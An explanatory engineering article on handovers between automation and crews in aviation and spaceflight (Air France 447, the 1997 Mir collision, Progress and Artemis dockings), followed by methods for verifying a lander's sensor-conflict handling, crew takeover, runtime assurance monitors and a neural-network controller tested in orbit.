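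The sensor conflict lasted about a minute and ended with the aircraft near 38,000 ft. By then the copilot at the controls had pulled it into a steep climb and it was stalling. The crew never recovered from the stall, and everyone aboard died.

The crew had no warning before the autopilot disconnected. The left display had dropped from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby instrument was wrong for longer. The flight recorder did not store the airspeed on the right-hand display, so nobody knows what airspeed the flying copilot saw at first. The other copilot quickly identified the loss of airspeed readings and noticed the climb, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. A handover message should therefore include the first thing to do as well as the reason for the handover.

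The disconnection also changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections, so they no longer prevented a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The other copilot read out the change, but the flying copilot kept pulling back on the stick. Mode confusion would explain this, though the copilot's actions do not prove it.

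The stall warning was also misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped when the measured airspeeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the flying copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the airspeeds became valid and the warning started again. A monitor that has lost its data should display "no data", because a crew can easily take silence to mean that the danger has passed.

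It was also not always clear who was flying. After about a minute and a half, the other copilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, but the flying copilot took priority back almost at once without saying anything. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time. The two sticks on an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing.

According to FlightGlobal, BEA attributed the excessive control movements to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Training may also have contributed. BEA lists a simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed for all three pilots during the 2008–2009 training season, but AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where the failure happened.

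### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Progress cargo ship hit the Russian space station Mir and punctured one of its modules. The station's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, was steering the ship by remote control from inside Mir. Unlike the crew of flight 447, Tsibliev expected to take over and had working controls, but he had no reliable way to measure the ship's speed.

Progress ships normally docked automatically with a radar system called Kurs. Russian controllers wanted to test the manual backup, TORU, at long range. In the first test, in March, the video failed and the ship narrowly missed the station. Controllers thought the radar might have interfered with the video, so they turned the radar off for the second test. *Collision in Space*, an article from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that Tsibliev could then judge speed only from the size of Mir on a television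 screen. NASA's *Collision and Recovery* adds that two crewmates were at the windows with handheld lasers to measure the distance, but they saw the ship too late.

Tsibliev took control 6 km from the station, when the ship was closing at about 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5.0. At constant speed, the ship would have been 5,350 m away after 100 seconds instead of 5,500, and Mir would have looked only about 3 percent larger than planned. The station was also hard to see against the clouds. When the ship was about 250 m away, roughly a minute before the collision, Tsibliev realised that it was moving too fast, but he could not stop it in time.

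Earlier manual takeovers had begun within 200 m of Mir. The flight rules normally called for an abort if the radar failed more than 1 km away, so the second test started in conditions that would usually have ended a docking. Tsibliev had last practised on a simulator four months before the test.

*Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (Cowing, 1997) reproduces the findings of RSC Energia, the company in charge of Mir. Energia blamed Tsibliev for braking late, failing to cancel the ship's sideways speed and continuing the approach when both its forward and sideways speeds were too high at 400 m. It also admitted that the test had not used all the available monitoring instruments and that leaving out the flight engineer was a mistake. Energia had good reason to stress the pilot's errors, since it was defending its decision to run the test, and a state commission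 had not yet finished its review.

In simulations after the crash, some other cosmonauts also missed the docking port or hit the station. Many of those simulations made the ship harder to fly by exaggerating a shift in its centre of mass, so they are weak evidence that Tsibliev flew well. The case against the test is stronger, because a simple readout of distance and speed would have shown that the ship was moving too fast at the start.

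### Handovers from a standstill

In March 2026, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov docked a Progress ship at the International Space Station by remote control. One of the ship's two Kurs antennas had failed to unfold after launch, and NASA named Kud-Sverchkov as the backup pilot about two days before the docking.

Zak (2026) describes the approach in *Progress MS-33*. Kud-Sverchkov tested the remote controls about 35 minutes before docking. The ship flew itself to about 200 m from the station, moved round towards the docking port and held its position. Kud-Sverchkov then switched to manual control, about 16 minutes before contact, and waited for mission control's permission to approach. The ship paused again 3 m away, then docked.

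Tsibliev had also flown by hand for about 16 minutes, but his ship was 6 km away and already closing too fast. Kud-Sverchkov's was holding still a short distance away, so he had time to check the controls and the picture before moving it. Neither Zak nor NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) mentions what distance or speed readings Kud-Sverchkov had.

A late handover can also succeed. *Progress freighter docks with space station to help discard Russian module* (Clark, 2021) reports that Sergey Ryzhikov docked a Progress ship by hand in February 2021 after its automatic system had a problem moments before docking. Cosmonauts still train for this. *Если автоматика подведёт* (Jin, 2026) describes an exam in August 2026 in which two cosmonauts each flew four simulated dockings, in light and in shadow, while identifying and reporting faults. But like Tsibliev's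 last simulator session, the exam took place before the mission, so the cosmonauts may need the skill months after practising it.

The crew of Artemis II took manual control as planned a few hours after launch in April 2026, using their rocket's discarded upper stage as a target. Under NASA's plan, Orion turned round automatically and stopped about 90 m from the stage. The crew then took control and made very small movements to check that it responded correctly, because problems are much safer to discover at that distance than close to the stage. They then flew to within about 10 m. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) quotes the pilot, Victor Glover, as saying that roll was "very, very slow" but pitch and yaw were quick.

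The crew aimed with a docking camera and a target about 60 cm across, which they needed sunlight to see because Orion had no docking lights. In 2020 NASA planned to add Orion's rendezvous sensors only on the next flight (NASASpaceflight, *NASA studying practice rendezvous options for Artemis 2 Orion*, 2020), so the crew probably judged distance mainly by eye. When Orion does dock, its software will use the same camera to measure the target's direction (Whiteaker, Reszka and colleagues, *Overview of Orion Docking Camera Bearing Algorithms*, 2022). A camera fault could affect both the automatic navigation and the pilot's view at once.

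NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the automation took over again after about 70 minutes and moved Orion away. Three days later, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew Orion for 41 minutes in two thruster modes, according to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026). These flights are good evidence of how Orion handles but weak evidence of how well a crew would take over after a failure, because nothing had failed and everyone knew when the switch would happen.

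### When nobody may be listening

An uncrewed spacecraft in safe mode hands control to people who may be asleep or out of radio contact. Even during a contact, they may not be watching the telemetry. Nobody was monitoring it during Hitomi's last three ground contacts. The spacecraft should therefore stay in safe mode and treat the handover as unfinished until a command from the ground acknowledges it. If no command arrives for several days, it should try its backup receiver and antenna in case its own radio has failed.

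Restarting a navigation filter may fix the problem but also erase the only record of its cause. Before the software restarts anything, it should therefore save the evidence to non-volatile memory, including the conflicting readings, the state estimate and its stated uncertainty, the residuals, the recent commands and the settings in use.

The spacecraft can't send all its saved data at once. Suppose it saves 50 measurements ten times a second for the last minute before the fault, at 16 bits each. That makes 480,000 bits, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to send over a weak link at 40 bits a second. Sending only one set of readings for every ten seconds would take 2 minutes. Before sending either version, the spacecraft should send a short message with its current mode, the check that triggered safe mode, the disputed readings, the battery charge and the time of its next automatic action.

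### Stale commands

A command that was correct when controllers sent it can be dangerous by the time it arrives. Suppose signals take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft near Mars, and the spacecraft enters safe mode after a fault. Controllers do not learn of this for 20 minutes, so commands they sent before then can keep arriving until 40 minutes after the fault. An order to turn by 30° might now point the antenna away from Earth.

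One protection against outdated commands is a counter that goes up each time the spacecraft enters safe mode. The spacecraft includes the new number in its telemetry and rejects any command that carries an old one. Controllers can't know the new number until they have heard about the fault. An expiry time on each command also guards against delays on the ground. A few rescue commands, such as switching transmitters, must work without the number so that controllers can recover a spacecraft whose transmitter has failed.

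The bolting robot instead discards any commanded position too far from the arm's current position, and if communication fails, it keeps following the last command it received. This is reasonable for an arm that can hold still. On a lander, holding the last tilt would build up sideways speed, and a distance check based on a wrong state estimate could reject a corrective command.

### Switching the automation back on

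Controllers should first find out why the spacecraft entered safe mode and check the attitude estimate against a sensor not used to produce it. They should test any new settings in a simulator before sending them. They can then restart the estimate with a large stated uncertainty and let the automation calculate commands without carrying them out. If those commands would counter a rotation that the sun sensor does not show, the estimate is probably still wrong.

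If the calculated commands look sensible, controllers can match the stored values and return one function at a time, starting with attitude control. Pagliara and colleagues similarly require an operator to approve each step before the robot begins the next. They point out that an operator can approve a faulty joint if the fault does not show up in the torque reading or the camera picture. On a spacecraft, ten minutes of steady attitude would not rule out a slow gyroscope drift, so the trial has to last long enough for the original fault to reappear.

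A timer can protect the spacecraft during the trial by returning it to safe mode unless controllers confirm that all is well. Controllers have to set the timer to suit the contact schedule. If it runs for six hours and the next contact is eight hours away, a healthy spacecraft will go back into safe mode before anyone can send the confirmation.

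## How to verify these functions before and during flight

Before the example lander flies, its engineers need evidence that one wrong source can't cause a crash, that the stated margins of error are right, and that a crew can take over in the time available. They can gather much of this evidence in simulators and laboratories. Some checks have to continue in flight, because the lander may meet conditions that nobody thought to test.

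### Requirements that a test can fail

A testable requirement states the conditions, the result and how often the result must occur. "The software shall handle sensor conflicts safely" is a poor requirement because engineers could argue over whether a given result violated it.

| Function | Requirement for the example lander | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving a conflict | With any one height source wrong by any amount, the software never cuts the engine above the ground | Fault injection, worst-case analysis, model checking |
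| Stating uncertainty | The true height is within the 95 percent margin in at least 95 percent of descents, over each type of terrain | Random simulation, flights over surveyed ground |
| Handing over | A crew that takes manual control brings the tilt within 2° and steadies the descent within 10 seconds, in at least 95 percent of trials | Simulator trials with crews |

The 10 seconds are the time between the crew's decision and the start of braking in the earlier time budget. The height sources in the first row include both the sensors and the state estimate. Schiaparelli's designers planned only for radar faults, so tests based on their list of faults would never have included a wrong attitude.

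Each requirement also needs a limit on the opposite mistake. Software that aborted every landing would satisfy the first row, and a margin of 3 km either way would satisfy the second. The engineers could allow at most one needless abort in 200 healthy descents and set a maximum width for the margin.

### Random simulation and worst cases

Monte Carlo simulation runs a flight thousands of times, randomly varying sensor errors, engine performance and terrain. It works well for estimating how often ordinary variations cause problems, but it can miss rare combinations of them.

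Suppose the lander starts braking at an estimated height of 750 m. It normally needs 450 m to stop from 30 m/s.

| Problem | Height needed to stop | True height when braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 m | 750 m |
| Speed 10 percent too high | 545 m | 750 m |
| Braking 10 percent too weak | 500 m | 750 m |
| Height overestimated by 200 m | 450 m | 550 m |
| All three | 605 m | 550 m |

The lander survives any one of these problems, but with all three it hits the ground at about 10 m/s. If each occurs independently in one descent in 20, all three coincide in one descent in 8,000, and a batch of 1,000 random simulations would probably not include such a case. A worst-case analysis sets all three to bad values and finds the crash in a single run. But it doesn't show how likely the combination is, so it can lead designers to add weight and fuel to guard against a combination that will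 almost never happen.

Both methods rely on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Schiaparelli's team used one simulator to verify that the lander could meet its main landing requirements. Tolker-Nielsen calls this approach state of the art, and NASA uses it too. But the inquiry found that the results become "meaningless" if one model, such as the parachute model, is not representative.

The team's parachute model left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, and running more simulations with the same model would not have corrected that omission. Even without this effect, some simulations before launch gave rotation rates above 150° per second. The gyroscope's limit was only 25 percent higher, at 187.5° per second, and nobody ran a worst-case analysis to see what could push the rate past it. After the crash, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent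 with a more detailed model, and the rotation rate exceeded the limit in a considerable number of runs.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends listing every component model with a plan for verifying it, varying each parameter to find the most influential ones, and then combining their worst expected values. For the parachute on the next mission, the inquiry also suggests a much cruder stress test that applies a force that swings in size and direction. This test doesn't need an accurate parachute model because it measures how much shaking the software can tolerate.

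### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a lucky run would have only a 5 percent chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
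| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. Strictly, if the engineers then change the software to fix the problem, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real flights. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits something that would destroy one lander in ten. That possibility adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, as much as the upper bound from 3,000 runs without a failure, and further runs on the same simulator can't reduce it.

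### Injected faults and real hardware

If an altimeter fails on one descent in 1,000, 3,000 random simulations will include only about three failures. Fault injection puts the failure into every run. After 300 injected failures without a crash, engineers could be 95 percent confident that such a failure destroys the lander less than 1 percent of the time. Multiplying by the failure rate gives a risk below one in 100,000 per descent, which would take about 300,000 random simulations to show directly. The result depends on how accurate the assumed failure rate is and how closely the injected faults resemble real ones.

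Testers need to vary the kind of fault, as Chidambaram and colleagues did, and also its timing. The software on Qantas flight 72 could withstand a single short spike but not a second one present 1.2 seconds after the first. Thirty runs, with the gap between spikes increasing from 0.1 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.1, would have included that case.

Hardware tests can reveal delays, wiring mistakes and sensor behaviour that a simulation leaves out. They are most useful in a closed loop, where the software's commands change the readings it receives next. If engineers only play back recorded readings, they can check that the software runs, but not how a wrong thruster command would affect later readings. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) criticises traditional spacecraft testing for often relying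 on recorded data.

Schiaparelli's hardware tests did not cover the condition in which the lander failed. Engineers could not feed simulated motion into the inertial unit, so they had to leave it out of the closed-loop tests and used it on the test bench only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its readings. After the supplier delivered the unit, nobody tested how it behaved at its limit. A test that spun it past 187.5° per second and timed the warning would probably have exposed the mistaken figure of 15 milliseconds.

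The test bench left out the same parachute disturbances as the simulator. This common-cause failure made agreement between them weak evidence that either was right. A real test can share this weakness. The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the drop would not have revealed the problem, because it would have taken place below the speed of sound.

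### A handover in which nobody has control

Model checking explores every state that a simplified design can reach and looks for any that breaks a rule. It suits handovers because their logic has a limited number of modes, and because people tend to test the sequences they expect.

Suppose the example lander has these rules:

- The two heights can start or stop differing at any time.
- If the heights differ while the automation is on, the crew can press "accept". This turns the automation off and the stick on.
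- If the stick is on, the crew can press "return". This turns the stick off, and the automation comes on if the heights agree.

Each rule seems sensible, including the last, since automation that can't determine the lander's height probably shouldn't take over. The design has three yes-or-no quantities, so eight combinations are possible. The lander can reach six of them from normal flight.

| State | Automation | Stick | Heights | How the lander gets there |
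|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Off | Agree | Normal flight |
| 2 | On | Off | Differ | A conflict appears |
| 3 | Off | On | Differ | The crew press "accept" |
| 4 | Off | On | Agree | The conflict ends while the crew are flying |
| 5 | Off | Off | Differ | The crew press "return" during the conflict |
| 6 | Off | Off | Agree | The conflict ends after state 5 |

In states 5 and 6, neither the crew nor the computer has control. The lander reaches these states in three steps from normal flight. It can't recover even if the heights agree again, because "accept" works only when the automation is on and "return" works only when the stick is on. A tester who pressed "return" only after the conflict had ended would miss the fault.

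The remedy is to keep the stick active until the automation has confirmed that it is flying the lander. If the crew press "return" during a conflict, nothing changes and the display shows the reason. The lander can then reach only states 1 to 4, and in each state either the crew or the automation has control, but not both.

This proof covers only the property the engineers checked. If the commander accepts control and then loses consciousness, the repaired design is still in state 3, with the stick on and nobody flying. To cover this case, the engineers would have to add the commander's condition to the model and require the lander to reach a safe fallback.

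The model also treats each switch as instantaneous. A real lander may switch by sending a message between two computers, and a lost message could leave both controls off. Adding such details quickly increases the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no quantities have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. Quantities such as height and speed vary continuously, so engineers must divide them into ranges or use other forms of proof. Hobbs and colleagues think formal proofs for neural networks that control vehicles are still limited to small problems and short periods.

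### Trials with crews

A model checker can show that the crew are able to take control, but testing whether they do so in time requires trials with people. By the formula above, 59 crews would all have to succeed to demonstrate a 95 percent success rate. If only 20 crews are tested and all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 percent. Having one crew repeat the task 59 times is no substitute, because the later trials mostly show how well that crew has learned it.

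Engineers can learn more from a small group by recording how long each crew takes. Suppose 20 crews steady the lander in 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, about 0.4 percent of crews would need more than 10 seconds. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail, about 1.4 percent would. Twenty crews are too few to establish which distribution is right.

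The trials, like training sessions, should include many descents in which nothing goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues recommend starting such trials while the interface is still a prototype, when designers can more easily change it. The same simulator can later train the crew.

### When a change makes old tests obsolete

ispace changed the landing site of its first mission after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its numerous landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The landing point had changed on a map, but for the navigation software this was as significant as a change of sensor.

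A software change can also revive a fault that engineers have already fixed. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes tests on two nearly identical spacecraft built to study the Sun. The team planned 31 fault-protection tests and chose ten core tests to repeat on both spacecraft and after software changes. The other 21 needed only one successful run each.

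One of those 21 tests simulated a fault in the onboard clock and left the spacecraft unresponsive. The engineers fixed a software bug, repeated the test successfully and did not schedule it again. Later software releases exposed the original flaw. The core tests did not cover it, and the team found it only because colleagues were using the whole set to check a simulator. A test that has found a serious fault is a strong candidate to repeat after every change.

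Repeating tests adds work. Including repeats, the team carried out 113 runs of 4 to 8 hours each and had to review more than 4 billion telemetry values. It built a tool to replay and plot the values, which sped up the review considerably. Without such a review, engineers could miss a run that ended safely for the wrong reason.

Engineers continued checking after launch. When one spacecraft deployed its main antenna, a switch indicated that the antenna had not opened fully. Engineers compared the spacecraft's rotation with its twin's during the same manoeuvre, found the same pattern and concluded that the switch had failed. A lander without a twin could be compared with a simulation instead, provided that engineers had checked the simulation against earlier flights.

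### Runtime assurance

During flight, a runtime assurance monitor can also check commands between the controller and the vehicle, and change or replace any that would break a safety limit. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers design this protection separately from the main controller. They can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and its backup, which is useful when the main controller is a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

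Suppose the example lander is 460 m up and descending at 30 m/s, so it needs 450 m to stop. A learned controller orders it to keep the same speed for another second. That would leave it at 430 m, too low to stop. The monitor can respond in one of two ways:

- A switching monitor hands control to a simple backup, which brakes as hard as it can, at 1 m/s².
- A filtering monitor makes the smallest change that keeps the lander safe. Here it would order about 0.66 m/s² of braking for the next second.

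Filtering interferes less with the flight and can enforce several limits at once. Switching is usually simpler, but it tends to be more cautious. A monitor can test a limit with a formula, as here, or simulate the next part of the flight to see whether the backup would still work. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a monitor that can change only the destination has less control over thrust or turning than one that can change those commands directly.

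All these monitors need to know the vehicle's state, and they often use the same estimate as the controller. Suppose the monitor would intervene at an estimated height of 450 m, but the estimate is 600 m too high. The estimate is still 600 m when the lander reaches the ground, so the monitor never intervenes and the lander hits the surface at 30 m/s.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a common class of safety filters as reliable when the full state is known and the model is correct. Other methods build in an allowance for error in the estimate. With the 533 m bound worked out earlier as its allowance, the example monitor would start braking at an estimated 983 m. The true height would then be 383 m, so the lander would still hit the ground at about 12 m/s. The allowance would also force earlier braking on every healthy flight, but it could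 be smaller if the estimate were more accurate.

The stated uncertainty may not reveal such a mismatch either, because navigation filters can absorb it, as *Co-State Based Data Fusion and Risk Aware Filtering for Spacecraft Navigation* (2026) points out.

A better monitor would have its own source of height data. If it received the altimeter's readings directly and braked for the lower of the two heights, it would stop the lander in this case. But a false low reading would make it brake too early and waste fuel, so engineers have to inject faults into the monitor's sensors as well as the controller's.

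### A neural network tested in orbit

Operators are reluctant to trust a new controller until it has flown, which makes them reluctant to fly it in the first place. The framework by Hobbs and colleagues, written mainly at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, is meant to build that trust through increasingly realistic tests, followed by monitoring in flight.

They applied it to a neural network that chose which way a small satellite should point. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation. It had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun.

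| Test | Number before the flight | What was real |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation | Thousands | Nothing |
| Processor in the loop | 10 | The flight processor |
| Hardware in the loop | 8 | The processor, attitude control board and reaction wheels |

The team also used a more detailed simulation between the first two stages. The processor tests revealed that the network was giving new commands before the satellite had settled after the previous ones, and that those commands were being calculated incorrectly. Thousands of basic simulations had not revealed either problem, so the ten runs were well worth doing, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even eight hardware tests without a failure would leave an upper bound of 31 percent on the failure rate.

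In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from the target as the Sun approached and kept it outside the forbidden zone. The satellite's attitude stayed within 5° of the simulated attitude for most of the flight, with the largest differences after big turns. This close match is good evidence that the models describe the satellite well, but the team ran the simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, and had not predicted the flight in advance.

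A monitor called BetterNet used activity inside the network to estimate the chance that the satellite would meet both pointing requirements. The team fitted BetterNet to simulated flights, then ran it on data from the real flight. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the target requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That is roughly 350 seconds of warning, more than three times the length of the example lander's descent.

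However, the satellite missed its target because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. If the Sun is less than 15° from the target, no attitude can both point at the target and avoid the Sun, and engineers can calculate the Sun's position years ahead. BetterNet therefore predicted a conflict that engineers might also have found with simple geometry. Its measure of unfamiliarity stayed low, which is consistent with a situation that resembled the training simulations. One flight can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

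The team had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults into the hardware tests, and left a full analysis of the runtime assurance for later work. The flight is encouraging evidence that a learned controller can work in orbit when its inputs are sound, but it doesn't show how the controller, BetterNet or the safety monitor would behave if two sensors disagreed.

### Test landings that differ from crewed ones

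Engineers try to make each test as close to the real mission as they can, a principle NASA calls "test like you fly". In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues (2026) accept that Artemis cannot always be tested this way, because some parts are joined for the first time in space. They recommend scoring each exception by its importance, so that managers know what risk remains.

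According to Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded*, NASA officials told the agency's Inspector General that the lunar lander programme follows this principle. The auditors nevertheless found missed opportunities, and NASA OIG concluded that "gaps remain in its testing posture". SpacePolicyOnline lists the main differences between the uncrewed test landings and the crewed ones:

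- The test landers don't have to carry life support or airlocks, and SpaceX's doesn't need its elevator.
- They will therefore have a different mass from the crewed landers.
- SpaceX's has to lift off from the Moon and fire its engines, but it doesn't have to reach orbit. Blue Origin's does.
- Neither has to demonstrate the whole return, from ascent to docking.

NASA officials told the auditors that they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. That is reasonable for a test of navigation and control, and a missing elevator matters even less. Mass matters more because, at the same thrust, a lander 20 percent lighter than the crewed version accelerates 25 percent more, so it would brake and handle differently. Engineers can correct for this in simulation, but they would then be relying on the model that the flight was supposed to test.

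The incomplete return is the most serious gap for a crew facing a sensor conflict, because their fallback is to abort and climb back to orbit. Even a full ascent from the surface would not test every abort, because an abort during descent begins while the lander is still falling.

An uncrewed landing also can't show whether a crew would notice a problem or take over safely. If the lander records its raw readings, estimates and stated uncertainty, engineers can replay the descent to crews on the planned displays. This would test how well crews recognise a conflict, but not how well they steer, because a recording can't respond to their control inputs.

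The Artemis III test in Earth orbit should fill part of this gap. NASA expects Blue Origin's test lander to carry the main electronics, flight software and control systems of the crewed version, and up to two astronauts will board it. The flight can test the software and hardware together, but not an altimeter over craters or a camera in lunar dust.

A single successful landing would leave an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate. Engineers would mainly use it to check the models behind thousands of simulated landings, for example by comparing the stated height margins with the lander's true path. They would then need time to correct any errors they find. Creech's chart shows SpaceX's uncrewed landing in the last quarter of 2027 and Blue Origin's in the first quarter of 2028, and NASA hopes to land a crew later in 2028.
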